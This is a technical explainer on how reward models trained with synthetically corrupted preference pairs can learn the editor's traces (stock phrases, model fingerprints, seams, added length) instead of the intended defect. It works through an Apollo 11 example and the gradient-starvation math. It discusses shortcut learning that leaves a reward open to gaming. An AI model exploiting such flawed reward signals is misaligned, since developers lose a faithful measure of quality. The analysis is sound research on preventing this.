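# When reward models learn the traces of synthetic editing instead of the defect

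## Reward models and preference pairs made by corruption

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers use that number to train the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses, or to filter its responses. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), pre-training teaches a model to predict the next word in a large body of human text, and a model with only that training tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including harmful and biased speech. So developers add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human annotators rank several outputs by some criterion, a reward model learns to turn the rankings into scores, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

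Common sources of the rankings include people, answer keys and the verdicts of other language models, according to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models.

### Training on pairs

The training data normally consists of pairs. Each pair holds a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winner" and "loser"). To get from pairs to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has nothing to do with language as such: it describes any contest in which two things meet and one of them wins. It sets the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ at

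$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

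Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, write the quantity to minimise, the loss, in the standard way:

$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi, D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of training pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $r_\phi$ is the reward model with weights $\phi$, and the logarithm is natural. The difference inside the inner brackets is the margin, which is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. At a margin of 0, the model gives each response a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and the pair's loss is about 0.69. At a margin of 2, the chosen response has an 88 per cent chance and the loss is 0.13. At a margin of −2, where the model ranks the pair wrongly, the loss is 2.13.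 Wrongly ranked pairs therefore have a strong effect on training, while correctly ranked pairs with a wide margin have almost none.

The loss contains only the two texts and which one was preferred. An annotator may have rejected a response because of a false date, but the loss has no term for the date or any other reason. The same is true of pairwise models, which Liu and colleagues prefer to Bradley-Terry models. Pairwise models read both responses at once and pick the better one without scoring each separately.

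### What the scores are for

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes best-of-N sampling as one of two usual ways to use a reward model. The policy writes $N$ responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the response with the highest score. This process does not change the policy's weights.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that achieves

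$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the distribution of prompts and $y$ is a response that the policy samples. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for straying: $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the same model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets how much the distance costs. In practice an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses, scores them and shifts the weights towards the ones with high scores, over and over.

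### Why developers want pairs from the policy itself

In both uses the reward model scores text that the policy wrote, which may look quite different from the text in the training pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore reports each reward model's accuracy both on-policy, using outputs from the initial policy, and off-policy, using outputs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

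*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared language models used as reward models for a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B. One was trained on responses from Qwen3-1.7B itself, one on responses from a weaker Llama 3 model, and one on responses from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Each improved on validation data from its own source, but the two trained on other models' responses did not improve results on the downstream task. The paper suggests poor generalisation as a possible reason but does not claim to have shown it. Malik and colleagues found that results after reinforcement learning can also drop significantly when the reward model does not come from the same model lineage as the policy, regardless of the reward model's benchmark score.

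*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) warns that a reward that is accurate on a fixed benchmark can still fail during training, because the policy drifts to new kinds of answers and may produce some that the reward scores too high. This did not happen in that paper's own runs, where the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy over 25,600 samples per run. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) tries to keep the reward model suited to the changing policy by renewing its data each round. When the reward model learned only from first-round pairs labeled by the original reward model, the policy ended 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval and 3.5 lower on ArenaHard, two benchmarks of chat quality, than with a mixture that added policy-comparison data.

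*InCo-DPO* (2025) is a counterexample, but from a different kind of training. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model at that step. A Mistral 7B policy did better with pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than with pairs from its own outputs. That makes sense when the policy learns to write like the chosen response, since it benefits from better examples. A reward model, however, has to rank what the policy writes, good or bad, and it is hard to see a substitute for the policy's own text for that purpose.

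New pairs need new labels, however, and *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) calls the cost of collecting human preferences the bottleneck in training good reward models. One alternative is to have the policy write several responses and let a model choose the best. A baseline in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores to pair the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses in each group, then trains on those pairs. But a reward model that misses some kind of error will miss it again when it labels the pairs. A separate judge model may do no better with subtle errors. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) put errors into responses, had models revise them with and without user feedback, and selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback removed the error. A strong judge preferred that revision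 in about 81 per cent of cases when a small model had written both versions, but in only 54.6 per cent when a strong model had.

Corruption creates preference pairs without a judge. The developer takes a good response and has an editor, which may be a simple program or a language model, put a fault into it. The developer knows which version is worse because the editor added the fault. The two versions form a corruption pair, and the developer can repeat the process on new outputs whenever the policy changes.

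### Making one pair

Suppose someone asks when Apollo 11 landed and who stayed in orbit, and the policy responds, "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. Michael Collins stayed in orbit." Both sentences are true. A developer could turn this response into a preference pair using the pipeline that Don-Yehiya and colleagues built to study feedback and judges. They did not train a reward model with it.

The developer starts with a response they assume is correct. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used OpenAI o3's answers to prompts from Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and assumed the answers were sound because o3 is a strong model. A developer training a reward model would start with the policy's own response instead.

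The editor, in their case Gemini 3 Flash, then receives the prompt, the response and one of four instructions: swap a cause with its effect, delete a crucial detail, replace a key entity with a related but wrong one, or reverse a piece of logic. The entity-swap instruction also requires the editor to keep sentence structure and tone exactly the same and add no disclaimers. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) used a cruder method that needs no such instructions, making its rejected texts by rule through truncation, shuffling, and pairing a prompt with a text from another example.

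The editor then returns the edited response and, in this pipeline, a log of the change and a rating of how hard the error is to spot. For the Apollo response, an editor told to swap an entity might return, "It is important to note that Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, while Buzz Aldrin remained in orbit." This is false because Aldrin was on the Moon with Neil Armstrong.

Corrupted responses should be checked, because editors sometimes fail to introduce a defect. Human annotators checked 96 of them. Of the 64 that answered hard prompts, mostly code and mathematics, 92.2 per cent had become invalid, compared with 59.4 per cent of the 32 pieces of creative writing. This is presumably because changing a name or reversing an event in a story can leave it no worse than before. An undetected failure produces a pair with a wrong label, so the risk of wrong labels depends heavily on the kind of text.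 A judge model also compared originals with corrupted versions and preferred the original in 96.6 to 99.4 per cent of cases, depending on the type of corruption. This is weaker evidence than the annotators' check, since a judge can prefer the original for reasons unrelated to the intended defect.

The label is the last step and costs nothing: the original goes in as the chosen response, the corrupted version as the rejected one.

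In the Apollo response, the editor put Aldrin where Collins should be. This error is the defect, which the edit was meant to introduce and the reward model should penalise. The editor also opened the response with "It is important to note that", joined two sentences with "while", and replaced "stayed" with "remained". These changes don't make the response false. They make up the editing trace, which covers any feature that the editing process leaves in a text apart from the defect.

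Now suppose the policy gets the astronaut wrong and writes something like, "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. Buzz Aldrin stayed in orbit." This is a natural error, one that the policy produces by itself, and it differs from the correct response only in the name.

| Response | Wrong astronaut (defect) | Editor's wording (trace) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | no | no |
| Corrupted | yes | yes |
| Natural error | yes | no |

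The training pair consists of the first two rows. In use, the reward model has to tell the first row from the third.

### Which side the editor rewrites

The Apollo pair is an example of degradation, in which the editor rewrites the rejected response and leaves the chosen response as the policy wrote it. This design is the easiest to run because breaking a correct response takes less skill than fixing a wrong one.

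Improvement turns the arrangement around. The policy's own output becomes the rejected response, and an editor, usually a stronger model, revises it into the chosen one. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, call their version CLAIR and write it in two lines, with $M$ for the policy:

$$y_l = M(x), \qquad y_w = \mathrm{Reviser}(x, y_l)$$

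They reason that two separately written responses differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and that a minimal revision should leave fewer such differences. GPT-4 Turbo revised outputs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 prompts. In one revision, it corrected a count of the Paris restaurants in a table from two to three. The revisions gave the strongest results of the four datasets the team compared, but the team trained the policy directly on the pairs, so the result does not show how a reward model would have performed. In the Apollo example, an improvement pair would start from the natural error about Aldrin, and the editor would correct it to Collins. The rejected response would then contain a mistake the policy actually made, which is a clear advantage over degradation. However, the editor must be able to find the mistake, and any trace of its editing would now be in the chosen response.

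An editor can also rewrite both sides of the pair. It would pair the corrupted Apollo sentence above with "It is important to note that Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, while Michael Collins remained in orbit." The two sentences share the editor's wording and differ in the name, but neither is the policy's own text any longer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues made this kind of comparison, again to test judges, between two revisions by the same model, one with feedback and one without.

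Developers often combine degradation with improvement in one dataset. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) built a training set of 11,346 synthetic pairs using improved versions of weak tutoring responses and degraded versions of good ones, and kept its human-annotated pairs for testing. Crome, the pipeline in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), also degrades some responses and upgrades others.

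A reward model trained on many pairs like the Apollo one can reach a low loss by detecting the editor's wording instead of the wrong astronaut. It will then rank new pairs from the same editor correctly but miss the same error in responses the policy generates.

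## What synthetic editing leaves behind in a text

In the Apollo pair, the editor made three unimportant changes along with the one that mattered. Other pipelines leave other traces, most of which come from the instruction the editor receives, the rule a program applies, the join between new text and old, or the editor's writing habits.

### Changes that belong to the defect

Some surface differences between the two sides of a pair are part of the defect itself, not traces of the editing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues illustrate their omission instruction with a database command. The original, "DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'", removes the inactive accounts. The corrupted version stops after "users" and removes every account. It is necessarily shorter, because the defect is the missing condition.

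We can distinguish traces of editing from the defect itself by asking what the policy would write if it made the same mistake unprompted. A policy that omits the condition writes the same short command, so the shortening is part of the defect. The natural error about Aldrin had no stock opening, which suggests that the stock opening in the edited version came from the editing.

A change that necessarily comes with a defect can still mislead a reward model. After training on thousands of pairs in which one response omits something, the model might score every short response low, including concise ones. But shortness would at least be present when the policy itself leaves something out.

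### Fixed instructions and fixed rules

A pipeline repeatedly gives its editor the same few instructions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues applied each of their four instructions to 500 difficult prompts. In their example of an entity swap, "Import the pandas library" becomes "Import the numpy library". Both are standard Python tools for working with data, so numpy is an obvious substitute. If an editor nearly always replaces pandas with numpy, the word "numpy" will predict rejection across the dataset, even though many correct answers import numpy.

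A model's editing habit can go unnoticed until someone reads the data. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, audited GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions, each made by hiding a span of a real document and having a language model write plausible wrong alternatives to it. The dataset's description gives one procedure for all subjects. Xin read ten of the code questions by hand, and in all ten the wrong option was the right one with a single token changed, such as "<" replaced by ">" or a loop bound moved by one.

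Models trained on a fixed set of synthetic edits can learn those kinds of edit instead of the general skill. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) trained models to repair code in which a program had planted bugs from a fixed list. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning overfitted to the kinds of bug in the training data. This result comes from models that repair code, not from reward models.

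Editing by rule has a cruder problem, because a program that moves words cannot check whether the result makes sense. Swapping two phrases in the Apollo response could produce text that a reader can reject without knowing any history: "Apollo 11 landed on orbit. Michael Collins stayed in 20 July 1969."

*SugarCrepe* (2023) measured how much this matters for image captions. In several benchmarks, a model must match an image to its true caption rather than to a false one, which a program makes by replacing a word, swapping two words or shuffling the order. *SugarCrepe* tested two models that never see the image, one that rates how well a statement fits common sense (Vera) and one that rates grammar. These two models beat the best of 17 CLIP models, which do see the image, on 9 of 10 benchmark tasks.

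*Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses perplexity to check its own captions for the same leak. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns low probability to a text's words. If the false captions usually have higher perplexity, a text-only model can pick the caption with the lowest perplexity without seeing the picture. Each true caption competes with four false ones, so the check focuses on the false caption whose perplexity is closest to the true one's.

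### Seams and silent corrections

A language model used as the editor writes fluent sentences, but they can contradict the text around them. Suppose the Apollo response had a third sentence, "Collins later wrote about circling the Moon alone." If the editor swaps the name only in the second sentence, Aldrin stays in orbit in that sentence, but Collins does in the third. A policy that had mixed up the two men would more likely have kept writing about Aldrin. A reward model could detect this contradiction between edited and unedited text without any information about which astronaut actually stayed in orbit.

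Deletions also leave seams, such as a later "as noted above" that refers to the deleted text. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore instruct the editor, when omitting content, to smooth over the surrounding text so that the gap is not obvious. But this requires the editor to rewrite sentences that had nothing wrong with them, which adds more of the editor's wording to the text. The checks on their pipeline tested whether the corrupted response was worse, so they don't show how many seams the smoothing removed.

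Editing models also fix things they weren't asked to fix. GPT-4o, for example, corrected typos when it rewrote responses for RATE, a method for measuring what a reward model responds to. Researchers in grammatical error correction call this overcorrection. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) studies the form of that task in which a model should correct clear errors without trying to make the rest of the text more fluent. Standard benchmarks for the task penalize a wrong change more than a missed error.

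The effect of a silent correction on a preference pair depends on which response the editor rewrote. In a degradation pair, the policy's typos stay in the chosen response and disappear from the rejected one. Over many pairs, typos then predict the better response, which is the opposite of what the developer wants. In an improvement pair, typos predict the worse response, which is fairly harmless to learn but still isn't the defect the developer meant to teach. Formatting can become a predictor in the same way, for example if the policy writes plain paragraphs and the editor returns bullet points.

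### Longer edits than the task needs

Zhu and colleagues measured how far models go beyond a small editing task. They took 400 short Python functions and had a program plant one or two bugs in each. Because they knew what the program had changed, they also knew the smallest repair, which in half the cases was a single token. They then defined the excess of a model's repair as

$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

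where $C$ is the corrupted function, $G$ the smallest repair and $M$ the model's repair. The distance $d$ counts the tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. An excess of 0 means that the model changed no more than it had to.

One of the functions needed a change to a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including code to check the inputs and handle missing values. Both versions passed the same five tests. Over 50 combinations of model and setting, the average excess was 0.195. When the prompt also asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average fell by about a third, to 0.131. Some of the excess comes from legitimate alternative fixes, but in a blinded audit of 100 repairs with a high excess, the edits were unnecessary in 82.3 per cent of the cases that could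 be decided.

These edits were repairs, so the result applies most directly to improvement pairs. An editor told to introduce a defect may behave differently. If it also adds material, the edited text will be consistently longer than the original, and length will predict the label. An instruction to preserve the original, like the one in the entity-swap prompt, probably reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

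### Generator fingerprints

The trace with the most evidence is the generator fingerprint, a model's habitual wording and style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five 2024 chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the right model 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

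They then altered the texts to find out what distinguishes the models, and trained a new classifier on each altered version. Accuracy was still 88.9 per cent with the words in random order, but dropped to 39.1 per cent with the letters in random order. Most of the signal therefore comes from word choice. A simple classifier that looks only at single words and two-word phrases reached 85.5 per cent. It relied on ordinary connecting words and phrases: "such as", "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Formatting also carries a good deal of the signal. A classifier that saw only the headings, lists and bold type, with "xxx" in place of all other text, reached 73.1 per cent.

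Rewriting by another model removed less than one might expect. Accuracy was 91.4 per cent after GPT-4o mini paraphrased the responses and 58.1 per cent after it summarised each in a paragraph. When Sun and colleagues asked four smaller open models for plain text without formatting, accuracy fell only from 96.3 to 91.4 per cent.

When Sun and colleagues varied only the sampling method for a single model, a classifier choosing between two methods was right at most 59.6 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by guessing. Two responses written by the same policy therefore have almost no fingerprint to separate them. The difference appears when a second model edits one of them. Four sizes of Qwen2.5 were easier to tell apart than samples from one model but harder than unrelated models, with 59.8 per cent accuracy against 25 per cent by guessing. An editor from the policy's own family would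 therefore probably leave a fainter fingerprint than an unrelated model.

Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, got what looks like the opposite result on paraphrase. Seven models wrote texts about financial risk, and a classifier based on word counts identified the source of 98.7 per cent of them, where guessing would give about 14 per cent. Accuracy was 96.7 per cent after another model translated the texts into a second language and back, 53.1 per cent after paraphrase, and 29.0 per cent after a rewrite in the style of company filings. A transformer classifier did worse on the restyled texts, at 9.4 per cent.

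The difference comes largely from the training data. Sun and colleagues trained on paraphrases to classify paraphrases, while Armstrong first trained on original texts alone. In a further test, a classifier based on short strings of characters scored 51.0 per cent on paraphrases after training on originals, and 99.8 per cent once its training data included paraphrases, so paraphrasing had changed the fingerprint but not erased it. The second figure is more relevant to reward models because they train on the editor's output itself.

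Armstrong also tested whether a classifier could separate generated text from human text, using AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random text of one class higher than a random text of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC stayed above 0.9999 under every rewrite, even where the classifier could no longer identify which model had written the text. However, the human texts were paragraphs from company filings and the generated texts were summaries, so the classifier may have relied as much on the type of document as on whether a human wrote it.

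### Short and partial edits

A corruption edit usually leaves much of the response unchanged. The closest evidence on such partial edits comes from *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), which used eight newer models from eight families, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Its classifier identified the source model for 81.4 per cent of unaltered responses, where guessing would give 12.5 per cent. Accuracy fell to 77.9 per cent when GPT-4o mini had paraphrased about a third of the sentences, and to 71.9 per cent when it had paraphrased all of them.

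This shows that the author's fingerprint survives a partial edit. A corruption pair raises the converse question of whether the editor's fingerprint is visible in text that someone else wrote. The paraphrasing tests don't answer it because they did not check for GPT-4o mini's fingerprint.

Another part of the study is closer to synthetic editing. Forty of the prompts supplied a passage and asked for a rewrite that kept its central meaning, and the classifier had to name the model that did the rewriting. It was right 35.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84.7 per cent for explanations and 95.3 per cent for arguments and advice. The classifier had trained on other sets of prompts, which may have lowered its accuracy. Accuracy also varied widely between models. The classifier recognised Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75 per cent of its rewrites, but GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B in only 12.5 per cent, no better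 than guessing. With 40 rewrites per model these figures are rough, but they suggest that how recognisable a rewrite is depends heavily on which model wrote it.

Modarres and colleagues also made the rewriters easier to recognise. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, and subtracted the average embedding of all eight responses to the same prompt to remove what the responses had in common. Accuracy on the rewriting prompts rose from 30.3 per cent with plain embeddings to 48.8 per cent. The Bradley-Terry loss has a similar structure because it uses only the margin between the two responses' scores. The two responses in a corruption pair share nearly all their content, so subtraction leaves the defect and the trace. The analogy is limited because the reward model still has to score each response without seeing the other.

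The classifier detects the fingerprint less reliably in shorter text. Modarres and colleagues took fully paraphrased versions of responses of at least 400 words, stripped of formatting and punctuation, and gave the classifier 50 words at a time. It was right about 22 per cent of the time on excerpts from the beginning or middle of a response and 27 per cent on excerpts from the end, compared with about 50 per cent on the whole response.

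An entity swap that follows its instructions exactly replaces one or two words, far fewer than 50, so the 97.1 per cent reported by Sun and colleagues is not the chance of spotting such an edit. A reward model's task is easier in some respects, because it separates only two classes and may see thousands of examples from one editor. But if only a single name has changed, the editor's style can affect only the choice of name. How far the fingerprint results apply therefore depends on how much the editor actually rewrites, which developers can measure by comparing the two texts in each pair.

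In the audit of GooseReason, Xin trained two classifiers to tell real options from generated ones using five surface statistics, including the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. The better classifier had an AUROC of 0.562 over 315,499 options, barely above chance. It reached 0.584 on mathematics but only 0.416, below chance, on code, where single-token changes seem to be the norm. Xin takes the code result to mean that the two classes have almost identical statistics. However, none of the five statistics would detect an editor that keeps turning "<" into ">", so very small edits can follow a template that these measures miss.

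### Detecting a trace and relying on it

All these classifiers only had to identify where a text came from. A reward model has to rank responses and may not use the same features, though there is some reason to expect that it will. In a review of earlier work, *DynaCF* (2026) lists response length, formatting patterns, verbosity, confidence markers and template-like expressions among the superficial features that reward models have come to favour. That list includes several of the traces described above.

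Xin tested directly whether a model uses the detectable traces of synthetic editing, though with a policy rather than a reward model. One copy of Qwen3-1.7B was trained on the original GooseReason questions, where only the correct option is real text. Another was trained on a version in which a model had paraphrased or restyled all the options. Both then answered test questions with every option rewritten, and the same questions with one wrong option restored to its original wording. A policy that relied on the difference between real and generated text should have done worse on the second set. The policy trained on the original data scored 2.1 percentage points lower on that set and the other scored 2.7 lower, so the trace in the original data had no visible effect.

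That is weak evidence against a shortcut that policies pick up easily. Each policy had one training run of only 60 steps. On unaltered questions they scored 28.3 and 29.9 per cent, where guessing among four options gives 25, so they had hardly learned the task, with or without the shortcut. The trace was also faint, much fainter than the fingerprints that Sun and colleagues found in whole responses.

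## Why training favours the trace over the defect

The editing trace and the defect both predict which response lost, so whether a reward model relies on the trace depends on how training divides the weight between them. A reward with only two features can show this division and is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Two features, one margin

Suppose a reward model reads two numbers from each response: $t$, the amount of editing trace, and $f$, the amount of defect. It subtracts a multiple of each:

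$$r(x,y) = -\,a\,t(y) - b\,f(y)$$

Training sets the weights $a$ and $b$, which start at zero. Real reward models end in a similar step. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design as a language model that turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, followed by a layer that computes their weighted sum.

In a degradation pair, the chosen response has neither trace nor defect. Give the rejected response a defect of size 1 and a trace of size $s$. The margin is then

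$$m = s\,a + b$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Differentiating the loss gives the change that one step of gradient descent makes to each weight, with $\eta$ for the step size:

$$\Delta a = \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,s, \qquad \Delta b = \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

The loss depends on $a$ and $b$ only through the margin, which combines the contributions of the two features, so very different weights can give the same loss. Suppose the trace is three times as strong as the defect ($s = 3$). A reward model with $a = 0$ and $b = 5$ responds only to the defect, and one with $a = 5/3$ and $b = 0$ responds only to the trace. Both have a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.0067 on every corruption pair, so more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them.

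Gradient descent still arrives at one particular combination. The updates to $a$ and $b$ share the factor $1-\sigma(m)$, so $a$ grows $s$ times as fast as $b$, and $a = sb$ throughout training. The trace therefore contributes $sa = s^2 b$ to the margin, while the defect contributes $b$. The strength of the trace counts twice because a stronger feature gets a larger weight, which is then multiplied by the feature's larger size. With $s = 3$, the trace contributes nine times as much as the defect. At a margin of 5, $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$, so the trace contributes 4.5 and the defect 0.5.

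When the policy makes the mistake by itself, neither response has the trace, and the margin is only 0.5. If the score differences also contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a correct ranking is the chance that a standard normal variable lies below the margin. That is almost 100 per cent for corrupted pairs and about 69 per cent for natural errors.

### A learning signal that fades

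The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ weights each pair in training. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.0067 at a margin of 5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this implicit hard-example mining, because training concentrates on the pairs the model separates poorly. But a corruption pair stops being hard once the model has learned the trace, whether or not it has learned the defect.

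We can calculate the cost in the example. If the steps are very small, the amount of training needed to reach a margin of $m$ is proportional to

$$\frac{m + e^{m} - 1}{s^2 + 1}$$

Raising the defect's contribution from 0.5 to 1 requires raising the whole margin from 5 to 10. Reaching 10 takes about 145 times as much training as reaching 5. If the pairs had contained no trace, the training that produced the margin of 5 would have brought the defect's contribution to 2.6 instead of 0.5, and the model would have ranked more than 99 per cent of natural errors correctly.

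The model could still learn the defect at this point from pairs with natural errors, but the training set contains none. Such a pair would have a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.38, about 56 times the weight of a corrupted pair.

### How strong the trace is

The value $s = 3$ is only illustrative. With $s = 1/3$, the same arithmetic gives the defect nine tenths of the margin, and an entity swap that changes only one name might well look like that. So the argument is that training favours the stronger feature. The trace will often be stronger when the editor rewrites a lot, because the same stock phrases recur in thousands of pairs, while the defect changes from a wrong astronaut in one pair to a wrong software library in the next. The reward model needs some general representation of falsehood to treat those errors as one feature.

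In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it predicts the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They trained small networks on artificial data with two features. The core feature predicted the class 90 per cent of the time. The shortcut was no more reliable, and usually less, but had a larger scale. When that scale was large enough, networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would, even when the shortcut was less reliable than the core feature, and this effect was stronger in deeper networks.

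Linear models, however, were relatively unbiased in these experiments. This seems to contradict the 9-to-1 split, but the two features in Hermann and colleagues' data sometimes disagreed, and a linear model can learn from the disagreements which one to rely on. In the example, the features never disagree. A linear model therefore leaves out part of the problem, because a deep network may rely on the trace even when some training pairs contradict it.

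Hermann and colleagues also drew the two features as a coloured circle and a coloured square. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied more on whichever shape covered more of the picture, even when its colour was less predictive. A reward model may similarly rely more on an editor's rewording, which can spread over a whole response, than on the wrong name, which takes up one or two words. Hermann and colleagues did not test text, however.

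The linear example also treats all pairs alike. Xie and colleagues studied how the size of an update varies from pair to pair in actual reward models. Write $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the lists of numbers that represent the chosen and rejected responses just before the final layer. The size of the update to that layer is exactly

$$\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\lVert h_w - h_l\rVert$$

where the second factor is the distance between the two representations. In the two-feature example, that distance is $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$ for a pair with trace and defect, and 1 for a pair with the defect alone. At equal margins, the first pair moves the weights 3.2 times as far. In a mixed dataset, then, the pairs that the editor rewrote most heavily would probably have the largest influence.

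On the benchmark RewardBench, the reasoning pairs, many of which differ by a single logical error, had the smallest distances and the weakest updates. Xie and colleagues then divided each pair's weight by its distance relative to a running average. Across two base models and two datasets, accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points and average accuracy by 1 to 2. These gains support the claim that the ordinary loss gives too little weight to subtle differences between responses. The reweighting would not change the 9-to-1 split, because it rescales a pair's trace and defect together.

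### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Neural networks tend to settle on the simplest predictive feature, which researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. A feature that needs one piece is simpler than one that needs four.

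In one of their experiments, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. Four standard image networks used only the digit. Replacing the photographs with randomly chosen ones left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4 per cent accuracy.

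Shah and colleagues also tested a simple feature that was right only 95 per cent of the time, alongside complex features that were always right. The networks ignored the complex features and reached about 95 per cent accuracy on test data. The same networks reached 100 per cent when the simple feature was absent. This suggests that a trace need not appear in every corrupted response to displace the defect.

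In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a related result: when a linear boundary can separate the classes, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on the direction of that boundary, even when many other features are useful. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports, however, that networks can retain complex features when the simple feature predicts only some subgroups. A reward model might therefore still learn something about the defect from a dataset in which only some pairs carry the trace.

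Gradient starvation, the mechanism in the two-feature example, is one proposed explanation for this bias. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which considers a class in which every example has one feature and only a fraction also has a second. Either feature alone identifies the class perfectly. After training, the network does not confidently classify an example that has only the second feature, because learning the common feature left little gradient for learning the rarer one. A natural error is like that example because it has the defect without the trace of editing.

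*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of one feature and $z_2^*$ the trained network's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_1^2)} < 0$$

that is, if making the first feature stronger weakens the final response to the second. The paper proves this inequality when the first feature is the stronger one and the two are slightly coupled. The proof covers two-class problems and networks so wide that they behave almost linearly in their weights. The two-feature reward shows the same pattern: at a margin of 5, the defect contributes $5/(1+s^2)$, which is 2.5 when the features are equally strong and 0.5 when the trace is three times as strong.

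The paper also trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. In one version, only a curve could separate the classes. Shifting the points slightly then opened a narrow gap for a straight line, and the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser didn't change this, but a penalty on the size of the network's outputs did, because it kept the first feature from growing so large that the gradient vanished.

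Such a penalty would not help in the two-feature example, where every update still moves $a$ and $b$ in the ratio 3 to 1. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, likewise found in theory that a shortcut can dominate a network even when training limits the margin. Their linear networks learned a feature faster when a larger group of examples shared it, and that feature kept more influence after training converged. An editor's stock phrase appears in a much larger group of examples than any particular false fact does.

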